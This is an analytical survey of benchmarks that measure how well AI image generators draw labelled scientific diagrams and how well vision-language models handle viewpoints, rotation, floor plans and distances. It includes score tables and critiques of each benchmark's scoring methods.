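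The table gives average scores for six of the generators on the content the prompts required. Nano Banana Pro is Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image.

| Generator | Objects | Labels | Relations | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 0.809 | 0.389 | 0.573 | 0.886 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.772 | 0.333 | 0.541 | 0.870 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 0.793 | 0.361 | 0.529 | 0.710 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.748 | 0.362 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
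| FLUX.2 [dev] | 0.724 | 0.289 | 0.424 | 0.686 |
| HunyuanImage-3.0 | 0.632 | 0.087 | 0.265 | 0.655 |

Every generator scores lowest on labels, but the combined score does not show how often labels are on the wrong part. GPT Image 2's 0.389 could mean that about 39% of its labels were perfect and the rest were missing or misspelt, or that about 78% were readable and spelt correctly but all on the wrong parts. The actual result is probably somewhere in between.

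FEPBench also measures how much of a picture's content is supported by the prompt or the original illustration. GPT Image 2 scored 0.479 for text, so about half of the text elements in its pictures had no such support. Having GPT-5.4 rewrite the prompts as clearer, structured specifications barely changed GPT Image 2's overall score for required content, which went from 0.663 to 0.666.

GPT-5.4 and a Qwen model graded the pictures. Three experts also rated 1,080 of them, and their rankings agreed closely with GPT-5.4's, with a correlation of 0.89 for required content. This agreement is better evidence for the ranking of the generators than for their exact scores, because a grader can rank pictures correctly and still score them all too high or too low.

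The other June benchmark is much smaller. Davie Chen (2026), in *Can AI Draw Science?*, wrote 32 tasks and has so far reported a pilot with eight of them, three systems and two pictures per task. Each picture gets four sub-scores:

- Text fidelity measures how many of the required labels appear and how accurately they are spelt.
- Semantic correctness is the share of required components and relations that the picture shows correctly.
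- Structural quality covers reading order, arrow directions, grouping and clutter.
- Convention adherence checks the drawing rules of the field, such as a blunt-ended arrow for inhibition.

SciDraw AI, a commercial platform for scientific illustration, scored 0.91 overall, compared with 0.64 for Qwen-Image and 0.57 for Ideogram v3. Its lowest sub-score was 0.74, for text fidelity, and it scored 0.98 on each of the other three. Text fidelity does not measure label placement, so a picture with every label spelt correctly but on the wrong part would get full marks for it.

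Chen lists five types of failure: garbled text, decorative pictures with no diagram in them, invented elements, reversed relations and broken conventions. In one case of garbled text, Qwen-Image wrote the name of the protein complex mTORC1 as "mTJRC1". The list has no category for a correct word placed on the wrong part. GPT-4o and Gemini graded everything except text fidelity, but they agreed only moderately, and human ratings are not yet available. The pilot is too small to rank current generators, with only 16 pictures per system, and it omits GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana Pro.

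Average scores also don't show how rarely a whole picture is right. In *IGenBench* (January 2026), a benchmark of infographics, Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the individual checks and GPT Image 1.5 passed 55%, but only 12% of GPT Image 1.5's infographics passed every check. For a published figure, passing every check matters more than the average score, since a single wrong label can mislead the reader.

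Newer tests use these generators as one step in a longer pipeline. *SciDiagBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems in October 2026 on drawing diagrams for scientific papers. In each system, GPT-5.4 read the paper and Nano Banana Pro drew the diagram. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored both the new diagram and the published one. The final score was the new diagram's score divided by the sum of the two, so 0.5 means the two diagrams scored equally. The best system, PaperBanana, reached 0.531. All four systems did better on layout than on logical accuracy.

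These scores overstate how close the systems are to human work. The simplest system scored 0.496, almost the same as the published diagrams. But when three doctoral students compared its diagrams with the published ones, they preferred the published version in 70 of the 105 pairs on which they reached a verdict. Wang and colleagues also left out data-driven maps, chemical structures and diagrams of physical principles, which they thought better suited to specialised software.

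The lowest-scoring system, AutoFigure, plans its pictures in a code format for vector graphics. Of its 110 diagrams, 98 had severe defects such as missing characters or overlapping text. GPT-5.4, used as an automatic grader, missed the defects in 52 of these 98, although a person could easily see them.

### From wrong labels to missing understanding

Marcus takes the errors in his two bicycle pictures as proof that the system has little "functional understanding" of the world. Written out in full, his argument has three premises and a conclusion:

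1. The pictures contain wrong labels and arrangements that could not work.
2. Anything that understood what the parts do would not make these errors.
3. A correct picture of an ordinary bicycle would be weak evidence of understanding, because the internet has hundreds of labelled bicycles to imitate. An unusual tandem is a fairer test.
4. Therefore the system does not understand how the parts function.

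The first premise is true of the pictures he shows, but two pictures are too few to establish how common the errors are. In their 2024 article, Marcus and Davis themselves warned against drawing conclusions from a few examples and against describing AI errors in terms meant for human errors. The third premise is reasonable, since Wang and colleagues removed some diagrams from their benchmark because a generator's output was suspiciously close to the published version.

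The second premise is harder to defend, because a product's language model may have the right information even when the picture is wrong. In November 2024, ChatGPT wrote that a rung is the part of a ladder you stand on, but failed to draw a ladder with a labelled rung. It also wrote that a violin's strings would lie flat without the bridge, but drew the bridge anyway, as Davis recorded. In July 2025, it explained that a cup full of holes would leak immediately, offered to fix the picture, and produced much the same cup. In cases like these, the error in the picture is evidence about the image generator or its link to the language model.

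Marcus's examples cannot show whether the language model had the facts right about the brake or the gear, because he reports no written questions about them. He could answer that a correct sentence may be imitation too, and that a product that understood bicycles would notice the mistakes in its own picture. Automatic checking is unreliable, as GPT-5.4's results on AutoFigure's defects show, but overlooking overlapping text is different from not knowing what a brake does.

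People also draw bicycles badly. For *The science of cycology* (2006), Lawson asked 81 people who were not cycling experts to add the missing frame parts, pedals and chain to a sketch of a bicycle. About 44% made at least one error that would have seriously impaired a real bicycle, such as running the chain around both wheels. Even when they only had to choose the correct picture from four, 40% made errors, so poor drawing skill was not the main cause. Among 68 experienced cyclists, 9% made a drawing error.

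This finding does not refute Marcus's argument. Lawson infers from people's errors that their understanding of bicycles is sketchy and shallow, much as Marcus does from the system's errors. But her results undermine the use of such errors to set AI apart from people, since many adults who can ride a bicycle would fail a similar test. Marcus concedes that the average person could not draw his tandem either. His standard is someone knowledgeable about bicycles, who would spot the problems at once.

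When a reader of Language Log asked how a psychology student would do on such a task, Liberman replied that he would expect a very bad drawing with correct labels, the opposite of what GPT-5 produced. This is plausible for body parts, whose names nearly everyone knows, but he had not tested it. Lawson's study cannot settle the question because her participants placed parts without naming them. Liberman added that a better comparison would be to have people and GPT-5 label the same existing picture. GPT-5 labelled the one picture he uploaded much better than the pictures it had generated, so part of the contrast with people may come from combining drawing and labelling in one task.

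## Spatial relations, viewpoints and rotation

To tell where a cup is from the position of a person in a photograph, a model has to do more than recognise them both. "Left", "right", "in front" and "behind" only have a meaning within a frame of reference, which is the standpoint used to judge direction. It may be the viewer's, another person's, an object's or the map's. A parked car has its own left side whichever way it faces in the picture, but a ball does not.

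Perspective-taking means working out how a scene looks from a position other than one's own, while the objects stay still. Mental rotation means working out how an object looks after it turns, while the viewpoint stays fixed. With a single mug on a blank background, both produce the same view, because a quarter turn of the mug reveals the same side as walking a quarter of the way around it in the opposite direction. The two differ when there are several mugs on a table, because turning one mug does not move the others.

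Projection flattens a solid onto a plane. A top view maps a point at (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*x*, *y*), discarding its height, so one block and a tower of three blocks look the same from above.

Perspective-taking, mental rotation and projection require keeping track of the viewpoint, whereas recognition mostly requires ignoring it, because an object such as a mug has to be recognized from any side. Perspective-taking depends on how far away things are and which way the other observer faces. Mental rotation and projection depend on the object's full shape, including surfaces that are hard to see.

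### One cup and two observers

Suppose you stand at (0, 0) facing north. A cup is at (−1, 2), and a friend at (0, 4) faces south. The first number counts metres to the east and the second metres to the north. Each observer has a facing direction **f** and a right-hand direction **r**. Subtracting the observer's position from the cup's gives the offset **d**. Then

$$\text{distance ahead}=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{f},\qquad \text{distance to the right}=\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

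where the dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results.

| | You | Your friend |
|---|---|---|
| Facing direction **f** | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| Right-hand direction **r** | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| Offset to the cup **d** | (−1, 2) | (−1, −2) |
| Distance ahead | 2 | 2 |
| Distance to the right | −1 | 1 |
| Where the cup is | Ahead, on the left | Ahead, on the right |

A model can make a mistake at any row. It may misjudge the cup's position, especially its depth, because a photograph shows left and right directly but distance only through cues such as size and overlap. It may identify the friend but not which way the friend is facing. If it takes the friend to be facing north, it will put the cup on the friend's left.

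It may also skip the change of viewpoint and report what is on the left of the picture. Or it may turn to face south without moving to the friend's position. Then **d** is still (−1, 2) and the distance to the right is 1, so the answer "right" is correct. But the distance ahead is −2, so the model has placed the cup behind the friend. This error would not show up in a question that asks only about left and right. Neither would two errors that each swap left and right, because they cancel out.

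Spatial wording can also be ambiguous. When your friend faces you, the same cup can be "to the left of your friend" from your viewpoint and "on your friend's right" from theirs. A fair test has to state which viewpoint it uses.

### From single objects to a new viewpoint

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, 2026) splits perspective-taking into simpler skills and tests each one. The benchmark has 2,739 questions in seven groups. The simplest ask whether several photographs show the same car, or which of two objects in one picture is on the left. Others ask which way an object moved or turned between two pictures, which picture shows its left side, and how it would look after turning by a given angle. The last group asks how a table of objects looks from the left, the right or the back. Every viewpoint lies on a horizontal circle around the scene, so there are no questions about above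 and below.

People answered 91.2% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 came first among 43 models, with 78.5%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 75.2% and the open model InternVL3-38B with 72.6%. These are averages, and scores differed widely between tasks. The table gives scores adjusted for chance, so 0 means no better than guessing.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the different car among four pictures | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
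| Left or right in one picture | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Which way a household object turned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| How a car looks after a turn | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Pick the picture taken from a new viewpoint | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Relation seen from the back, starting relation stated | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Relation seen from the back, picture only | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Relation seen from the side, starting relation stated | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
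| Relation seen from the side, picture only | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Both models match people at recognising a car from different viewpoints and at telling left from right in a single picture, but they fall far behind people on tasks that involve rotation.

The last four rows separate errors in reading the picture from errors in reasoning. In two of them, the question states the starting relation, for example that the clamp is in front of the marker, so the model doesn't have to read it from the picture. From the back, the nearer object becomes the farther one, and a model can answer by swapping the two. From the side, depth becomes left and right, so the nearer object appears on the right to someone standing on the left of the scene. With the relation stated, GPT-5 scored 1.00 on back views and 0.53 on side views. Most of its shortfall on side views is therefore a reasoning error, and having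 to read the picture lowers its score by a further 0.15.

Other models have more trouble reading the scene. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 also scored 1.00 on the view from the back when the relation was stated, but only 0.35 and 0.15 when they had to find it in the picture. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.27 when asked which object is in front, so it makes errors even without a change of viewpoint.

Many small models failed even when the spatial relation was stated. Of 39 models, 16 scored below chance on the view from the back, and four got fewer than 10% right. With two options, a score that low requires consistently applying a wrong rule. Most likely, these models repeated the stated relation without changing the viewpoint.

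Zhang and colleagues normally shrank the images to at most 256 pixels. Giving 26 open models the original images, which had nearly ten times as many pixels, did not consistently improve accuracy.

Models also struggle with viewpoint rotation when there are no pictures. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) tested them on series of rotations described in words. People answered every question correctly. Each extra step gives a model another chance to make an error in tracking which way it is facing, and accuracy fell as steps were added. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B, a text model, fell from 88.6% with two steps to 62.3% with five. With thinking mode on, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 81.3% to 39.3%, which was lower than its 56.2% on five-step questions with thinking off.

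### Bias towards the camera

Zhang and colleagues tested frames of reference most directly with pairs of photographs showing a person before and after a turn. They asked which way the person turned, in one version from the viewer's perspective and in the other from the person's own. The two versions have opposite correct answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro answered about 97% of questions correctly in the viewer's frame and about 17% in the person's (scores of 0.94 and −0.66). It gave the viewer's answer to about 83% of the questions that explicitly asked for the person's. Molmo-7B, a small open model, had the same two scores. GPT-5 did much better in the person's frame, with 78% correct, but worse in the viewer's, with 81%.

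Zhang and colleagues conclude that models have a strong bias towards the viewer's perspective, but their detailed scores show it clearly in only a handful of the 43 models, because most were close to chance in both frames. The bias also depends on the question. When the task was to choose the photograph showing the left or right side of a face, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in the person's frame (0.37) than in the viewer's (−0.72). A default frame that changes with the type of question fits these results better than a constant bias towards the viewer's perspective.

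People also have default frames. When asked which way a person had turned, they scored 0.61 in that person's frame but only 0.25 in the viewer's, or about 80% and 62% correct. In the viewer's frame, GPT-5 scored higher than people did, and Gemini scored much higher. The human average of 91.2% therefore does not mean that people switch frames without effort.

Frontier models newer than those in SpinBench still confuse the requested perspective with the camera's, according to *LeRF* (September 2026). Giving a model an explicit reference frame improved its accuracy substantially, which suggests that part of the difficulty is establishing the other observer's directions. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about what the diver could see, in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, looks similar.

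### Rotating, projecting and completing abstract solids

When a model sees photographs of familiar objects such as mugs and cars, it can draw on what it already knows about them. *PureSpace*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, removes that help by using generated abstract solids. Each solid is a stack of flat layers with right-angled outlines, drawn on a 20-by-20 grid, and each question has four pictures as answer choices. In the rotation task, the correct picture shows the solid turned by 45 degrees. In the projection task, it shows the solid from directly above, and in the completion task, it shows the piece that would complete a full cube.

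Each task has an easy and a hard version. In the easy version, the wrong options come from unrelated solids. In the hard version, they come from copies of the correct solid with one corner of one layer moved. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where chance is 25%.

| | Rotation, easy / hard | Projection, easy / hard | Completion, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 40.3 / 31.0 | 39.3 / 43.6 | 36.4 / 29.0 |
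| GPT-4o | 37.4 / 33.9 | 35.7 / 57.3 | 35.8 / 42.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.8 / 26.0 | 35.6 / 44.1 | 29.1 / 36.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 26.8 / 27.0 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 35.1 / 48.3 |
| People | 96.9 / 90.6 | 100.0 / 99.4 | 94.4 / 92.5 |

The human scores come from 16 participants who answered 60 questions. People found the hard version slightly harder on all three tasks. The models did not show this pattern, and several did better on the hard questions. GPT-4o scored more than 21 points higher on the hard version of the projection task. Each model score is based on 1,200 questions, so that difference is far too large to be noise.

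Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack a coherent way of handling space. That may be right, but the design of the hard questions could explain the surprising gains more simply. Each wrong option is the correct solid with one change, so two wrong options usually differ from each other by two changes. The correct picture therefore resembles the other three most closely, and a model could find it without looking at the original solid. Testing models with only the four options would show whether they can do this. If they are using this shortcut, the hard scores overstate their ability.

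The clearest result is on rotation, where no model scored above 41% on the easy version or 34% on the hard one. However, the models were not prompted to reason step by step, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

*LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compares models with children on six cognitive tasks. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics, but all performed roughly at chance on mental rotation.

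### Questions about real photographs

Questions about abstract solids have exact answers, but they leave out the clutter of real scenes. For *SpatiaLab*, Wasi, Faisal and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,400 questions about real images, some from the web and some they took themselves. An average image contains about 21 objects, 12 of them partly hidden. The questions fall into six categories, and each question has a multiple-choice and a free-answer version.

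InternVL3.5-72B scored highest of the models on multiple-choice questions, with 54.93% against 87.57% for people. GPT-5-mini scored highest on free-answer questions, with 40.93% against 64.93% for people, and came close to the top in multiple choice. The table compares GPT-5-mini with people (percentage correct).

| Category | GPT-5-mini, multiple choice | People, multiple choice | GPT-5-mini, free answer | People, free answer |
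|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D geometry | 48.7 | 93.7 | 45.4 | 73.5 |
| Depth and occlusion | 54.8 | 74.1 | 34.7 | 50.2 |
| Orientation | 60.4 | 91.6 | 37.1 | 70.3 |
| Relative position | 62.7 | 91.5 | 49.5 | 69.8 |
| Size and scale | 44.8 | 88.9 | 42.5 | 65.5 |
| Navigation | 56.5 | 87.8 | 37.1 | 62.9 |
| All questions | 54.3 | 87.6 | 40.9 | 64.9 |

Guessing explains the roughly 13 points that GPT-5-mini loses when the answer options are removed. Adjusted for chance, its multiple-choice score is 39%, slightly below its free-answer score. InternVL3.5-72B has an adjusted multiple-choice score of 40% but answered only 23.4% of the free-answer questions correctly, so it depended heavily on having options to compare.

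People also do worse without answer options, scoring 65% in free answers compared with 83% on multiple choice after adjusting for guessing. Some questions are probably ambiguous without options to show what kind of answer is wanted. The grader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, also matched the majority verdict of human graders only 88% of the time. A perfect score on the free-answer version may therefore be impossible, and the human score is a better yardstick than 100%.

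Gemini 2.5 Pro's published score of 45.45% on free questions about depth and occlusion may not be directly comparable with the human score of 50.2%. No whole number of correct answers out of 259 gives 45.45%, so the model's score probably comes from a smaller set of questions.

Wasi and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Models often confused one object with another in crowded scenes. They judged an object's size by how big such objects usually are and overlooked evidence in the picture. They also missed thin or half-hidden structures when judging depth order. Errors were more frequent when a question required two cues at once, such as depth order and relative size.

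These models also date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-6 Astra, a current model, still fell far behind people on free-answer questions about photographs in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*. However, the two tests use different questions, so we can't compare their scores to measure progress between models.

### Errors in newer models

Newer models are much better at some viewpoint tasks, but a small rotation can still lower their accuracy. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) requires a model to combine several views of the same scene. With three views and no rotation, accuracy rose from 25% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.8. When the test included a 23-degree rotation, accuracy fell to 58% for Sonnet 5 and 64% for Opus 4.8.

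Larger angles were not always harder. One Gemini model scored 65% at 68 degrees, 78% at 90 degrees and 63% at 113 degrees. Another scored 38%, 61% and 37% at the same angles. A quarter turn only swaps the two coordinates and changes one sign, while a turn of 68 or 113 degrees mixes them. In the earlier example, if you turn 23 degrees to your left, the cup is still on your left, but only by about 3.6 degrees, so a rough estimate of its position is no longer enough. The peaks at 90 degrees suggest that these models follow rules that work for simple turns. By contrast, classic mental rotation experiments cited by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people often turn an imagined object continuously.

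Lin (2026), in *StateSight*, examined where the errors of two recent models begin. The tasks were to identify opposite faces of a cube from its unfolded net, count the blocks in a tower where some are hidden, and count the connected grey regions in a flat grid. Lin tested the models on 300 questions per task and 30 adults on 20 per task.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
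| Cube nets | 59.3% | 53.3% | 80.8% |
| Block towers | 33.3% | 18.7% | 68.8% |
| Connected regions | 28.3% | 7.3% | 64.3% |

In a separate run, Lin asked the models to explain their answers and classified 180 responses. Of the 116 wrong ones, 72 started from an incorrect reconstruction of the picture and 41 followed a faulty procedure. Two had both errors, and one included an invented visual fact. On the towers, the models often left out the hidden blocks that support the visible ones.

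These scores are probably lower than the models' best, because Lin switched off their reasoning and gave GPT-5.5 the images at low detail, which could cause misreadings. The errors were classified automatically from what the models wrote, which may not match how they reached their answers. By this classification, misreading accounts for about 62% of the errors. In contrast, on SpinBench's side views, most of GPT-5's loss remained even when the question stated the relation.

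### One ability or several

If spatial reasoning were a single ability, a model that improved at one spatial task should improve at the others. *Spatial-DISE* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2025) can be used to test this because it divides tasks by whether they concern one object or the relations between several things, and by whether anything has to move. It classes projection as a fixed relation between an object and an observer, and fitting separate parts together as a changing relation between objects.

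The reasoning version of Doubao 1.5, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 61.9% on fitting parts together, up from 31.0% for the base model. On projection it scored 31.4%, down from 37.1%. The drop is within the margin of error, but the gain is not. The improvement in assembling parts did not carry over to projection. The small networks that Li and colleagues trained on single PureSpace tasks also mostly failed to transfer to other tasks.

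There is some evidence that these tasks depend on a common ability. The two models with the best overall scores on SpinBench also came first and second on mental rotation. Across all models, accuracy on viewpoint questions that state the relation correlated with overall accuracy at 0.79, although the overall score includes those questions. Models also tended to be less accurate on tasks that took people longer (a correlation of −0.54).

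General improvement across models could produce much of this pattern. In LEVANTE-bench, larger models were more accurate across the tasks, including vocabulary and mathematics. Almost any two skills will correlate in a collection that ranges from tiny open models to GPT-5, so the correlation is not enough to establish a specifically spatial ability.

Even when a model answers a task correctly, it may not be using the skills the task seems to require. In *Spatial-IQ*, Rim, Long and colleagues (2026) asked models to count stacked objects, including hidden ones, and to answer nine simpler questions about each scene, such as how many columns it has and how many objects are visible. People who counted correctly usually got the simpler questions right too, but the best models often gave the correct total while failing the questions that should lead up to it.

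Rim and colleagues found that a correct count is weak evidence that a model has worked out the structure of the stack, though they asked each question separately and so could not determine how the model arrived at its total. Similarly, a high score on one kind of viewpoint question is weak evidence that a model will do well on another. GPT-5 answered perfectly when it had to imagine a scene from the back, but its chance-adjusted score was just over half the maximum when it had to imagine the same kind of scene from the side.

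## Working out the layout of a place from several views

Someone who has seen an apartment one room at a time has to combine the views into a cognitive map, an internal record of how the parts of a place are arranged and connected. With this map, they can plan a route between two rooms even if they have never walked it. Frey (2026), in *4MT-VLM*, adds that such a map must not depend on where the observer stands.

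A map can show connections correctly but get distances wrong. Many transit maps show which stations a line joins but distort how far apart they are. Similarly, a floor plan of an apartment can show the hall three times too long and still show correctly which rooms the doors connect. A mirror image of an accurate floor plan would get both connections and distances right but directions wrong, because every left turn would become a right turn.

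### Matching views and filling gaps

Suppose one photograph shows a white door at the end of a hall and another shows a white door beside a fridge. If they are two sides of the same door, the hall and the kitchen connect. A model that treats them as different doors may miss the connection or invent an extra room, while a model that mistakes two doors for one will connect rooms that have no door between them. To decide, the model has to match small details across the photographs, such as the floor visible through the opening, despite changes in angle and lighting.

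Photographs also leave things out. A picture taken from a bathroom doorway shows the bath but not the doorway itself or what is behind the camera. A viewer has to infer those parts from other pictures or from knowing how apartments are usually built.

Video makes matching views easier because neighbouring frames overlap. But a viewer must keep track of every turn the camera makes, and misjudging one puts everything after it in the wrong direction. More images don't necessarily help a model. In the benchmark *MindCube* (2025), models answer questions about scenes shown in only a few images, including questions about objects hidden in some of them. Adding in-between views from recorded video did not help, although the benchmark's developers had expected it to.

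*Thinking in Space* (2024) introduced VSI-Bench, which tests how well models remember spaces they have seen on video. The paper found that the models of the time had particular trouble converting the viewer's frame of reference into one independent of the viewer. Prompting them to reason in words did not improve their spatial answers, but having them build an explicit cognitive map first improved their judgements of distance.

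### Drawing a floor plan from photographs

Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, released in May 2026, tests whether a model can produce such a map. The model works as an agent that can open files, write code and revise its work over many steps. For each of 50 apartments in turn, it receives about 20 interior photographs and has to draw a floor plan. It keeps a notepad throughout, where it can record strategies and patterns it has noticed.

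The drawing must follow strict rules so that software can read it. In the first version of the test, described in *Blueprint-Bench* (Petersson, Backlund and colleagues, 2025), walls are black lines, doors are green and each room has a red dot in the middle. The software starts from each dot, fills the room out to its walls and measures the area. It then looks for green pixels along the walls to find which rooms connect. Petersson and colleagues had first tried using language models to read the plans, but these often marked neighbouring rooms as connected when there was no door between them.

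The software compares the drawn plan with the true one on six sub-scores:

| Sub-score | Weight | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard similarity | 50% | Which rooms connect |
| Degree similarity | 20% | How many doors each room has |
| Density similarity | 10% | The share of all possible connections that exist |
| Room count | 10% | The number of rooms |
| Door count | 5% | The number of doors |
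| Orientation | 5% | How many doors run each way on the plan |

Jaccard similarity is the number of connections that both plans contain, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Suppose the true doors are hall–kitchen, hall–bedroom, hall–bathroom and bedroom–balcony, while the drawn plan has hall–kitchen, hall–bedroom and kitchen–bathroom. The plans share two connections. Two more appear only in the true plan and one only in the drawing, which makes five in all:

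$$J=\frac{\text{shared connections}}{\text{connections in either plan}}=\frac{2}{5}=0.4$$

This sub-score has a weight of 50% and contributes 0.2 out of a possible 0.5 to the total. Missing doors and invented doors both lower it, so a model cannot raise it by connecting every room to every other.

Andon Labs then rescales the total so that a random baseline scores 0 and a perfect plan scores 1. In the first version, the baseline plans came from models that drew a typical apartment without seeing any photographs. A score of 0 in that version therefore means that a model did no better than guessing from what apartments are usually like.

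The table shows part of the leaderboard as of late October 2026.

| | Score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.586 |
| People | 0.586 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.544 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.512 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.497 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.362 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.304 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.265 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.145 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 0.000 |

When the test came out in May, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the top three. All the models already scored about 90% on room count, and the weaker ones lost points mostly on identifying which rooms connect. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google built for robots, did not beat the random baseline.

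### Whether models have caught up with people

The tie between Gemini 4 Carbon and people is imprecise because the human score comes from only 12 of the 50 apartments the models drew. If scores vary between apartments with a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, the standard error is about 0.06 for the average over 12 apartments and about 0.03 for the average over 50. A true difference of 0.1 in either direction could then easily go unnoticed. The 12 apartments may also have been easier or harder than the rest. For the first version, Petersson and colleagues compared people and models on the same 12.

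The scoring also penalizes some errors much more heavily than others. None of the six sub-scores measures room size directly. But in the first version, the software couldn't identify rooms as kitchen or bedroom, so it numbered them from largest to smallest and matched them by number. A mistake about size could therefore cause correct doors to be marked wrong.

Suppose the rooms in the example above, from largest to smallest, are the bedroom (1), kitchen (2), hall (3), bathroom (4) and balcony (5). Someone draws every door correctly but makes the kitchen slightly larger than the bedroom, so these two swap numbers.

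| Door | Numbers in the true plan | Numbers in the drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Hall–kitchen | 2–3 | 1–3 |
| Hall–bedroom | 1–3 | 2–3 |
| Hall–bathroom | 3–4 | 3–4 |
| Bedroom–balcony | 1–5 | 2–5 |

The pairs 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 appear in both columns, while 1–5 and 2–5 each appear in only one. The Jaccard similarity is therefore 3/5 = 0.6, even though every door is correct.

The 2025 scoring matched rooms by size, so people lost points when their plans had the rooms in the wrong order of size, even though all the plans had the correct connections. Petersson and colleagues suspected that a different scoring method would have put people much further ahead. Version 2 keeps the same six weights. If it also matches rooms by size, a score of 0.586 could belong to a person who gets every door right but misjudges some areas, or to a model that gets some of the doors wrong. Publishing each sub-score for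 Gemini 4 Carbon and for people, with rooms matched by name, would show which kind of error lowered the score.

Version 2 also does not penalize rotated or mirrored plans, according to Epoch AI's *Blueprint-Bench 2*. Ignoring rotation is fair because the photographs do not show which way is north. But a mirrored plan still gets full marks, even though it would send a visitor left instead of right at every turn. The shapes of rooms don't affect the score either.

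Andon Labs reports that the best models use the notepad to build up knowledge of typical apartment layouts, which they could then use to fill in what the photographs leave out. People do this too, and it is legitimate, but it means that part of the score may reflect good guesses about unseen doors.

These points suggest that the best model now produces floor plans that score about as well as human ones on a measure that depends mostly on connections. They don't establish that the model understands space as well as people do. Even if people are still ahead, this is a large improvement since September 2025, when most models did no better than the random baseline.

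### Distances and directions

Photographs can show how the parts of a place connect without showing how many metres apart they are. If a point is *X* metres to the right of a camera and *Z* metres in front of it, its horizontal position in the picture depends only on the ratio *X*/*Z*, so doubling both leaves the picture unchanged. A set of photographs also stays the same if the distances between the camera positions double as well, so a perfect doll's house can produce the same set of pictures as a real house. To work out distances in metres, a viewer must recognise something whose size is known, such as a standard door.

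Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation*, scored relative layout and real distances separately. Their benchmark, ReconSpatial, shows a model several photographs of an indoor, tabletop or outdoor scene, with each object to be located outlined and named in one of them. The model must give the position, size and orientation of a box around each object, with position measured in metres from a point directly below the first camera. It therefore has to recognise the objects in the other photographs and work out how the camera moved.

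The Structure score measures relative layout. It compares which objects are nearest neighbours (again using Jaccard similarity), the overall shape of the arrangement, and the order of objects from left to right, front to back and bottom to top. A random layout scores about zero. Unlike Blueprint-Bench 2, this score penalises a mirrored scene.

The Metric score covers how close each object is to its true position, how well the boxes overlap with the real ones, and whether the whole scene has the right scale. If *s* is the factor by which one must multiply the predicted scene to fit the true one, the scale component is

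$$S_{\text{scale}}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{|\ln s|}{\ln 2}\right)$$

A scene in which every distance is 25% too long needs *s* = 0.8 and scores 0.68. A scene that is twice or half the correct size scores 0.

| | Structure | Metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 81.4% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 68.5% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.1% | 38.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.0% | 28.6% |
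| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.3% | 29.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.5% | 24.3% |

All 18 models scored higher on Structure than on Metric in all three kinds of scene. Several of the researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, but the gap appears in every company's models. The exact size of the gap means little, because the two scores are calculated differently and a more generous tolerance would raise Metric. The problem is clearer in individual scenes, such as a room where Qwen3.8-Max scored 75.7 on Structure but placed the objects an average of 1.82 metres from their true positions.

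On this test, scores for distances and layout have improved about equally fast relative to their shortfalls. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra, Metric rose by 30 points and Structure by 16. These gains removed 42% of GPT-5.5's shortfall on Metric and 47% on Structure.

Models score lower on distance questions in a stricter test, *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026), which has 500 questions about 20 scenes. A distance counts as correct only if it is within 10% of the true value, or within 10 centimetres for short distances. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the six question types.

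| | Relative position | Depth | Rotation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 77.1 | 69.9 | 27.7 | 17.9 |
| GPT-5 | 90.4 | 92.8 | 56.6 | 17.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.6 | 97.6 | 69.9 | 33.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.8 | 91.6 | 72.3 | 27.4 |

From GPT-4o to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy rose by almost 45 percentage points on rotation but by less than 10 on distance. The distance percentages are consistent with a set of 84 questions, so that gain amounts to eight answers and could be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, did better on distance than Astra. The 10% tolerance is hard for anyone to meet by eye, so these scores do not show that models are worse than people at estimating distances in metres.

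The two tests' results are compatible because ReconSpatial gives partial credit. Improving an answer from 60% too long to 20% too long can raise the Metric score, while *Ropedia Xperience 2* would count both answers as wrong. So models have become better at judging roughly how far apart things are, but there is much weaker evidence that they can give a distance accurately.

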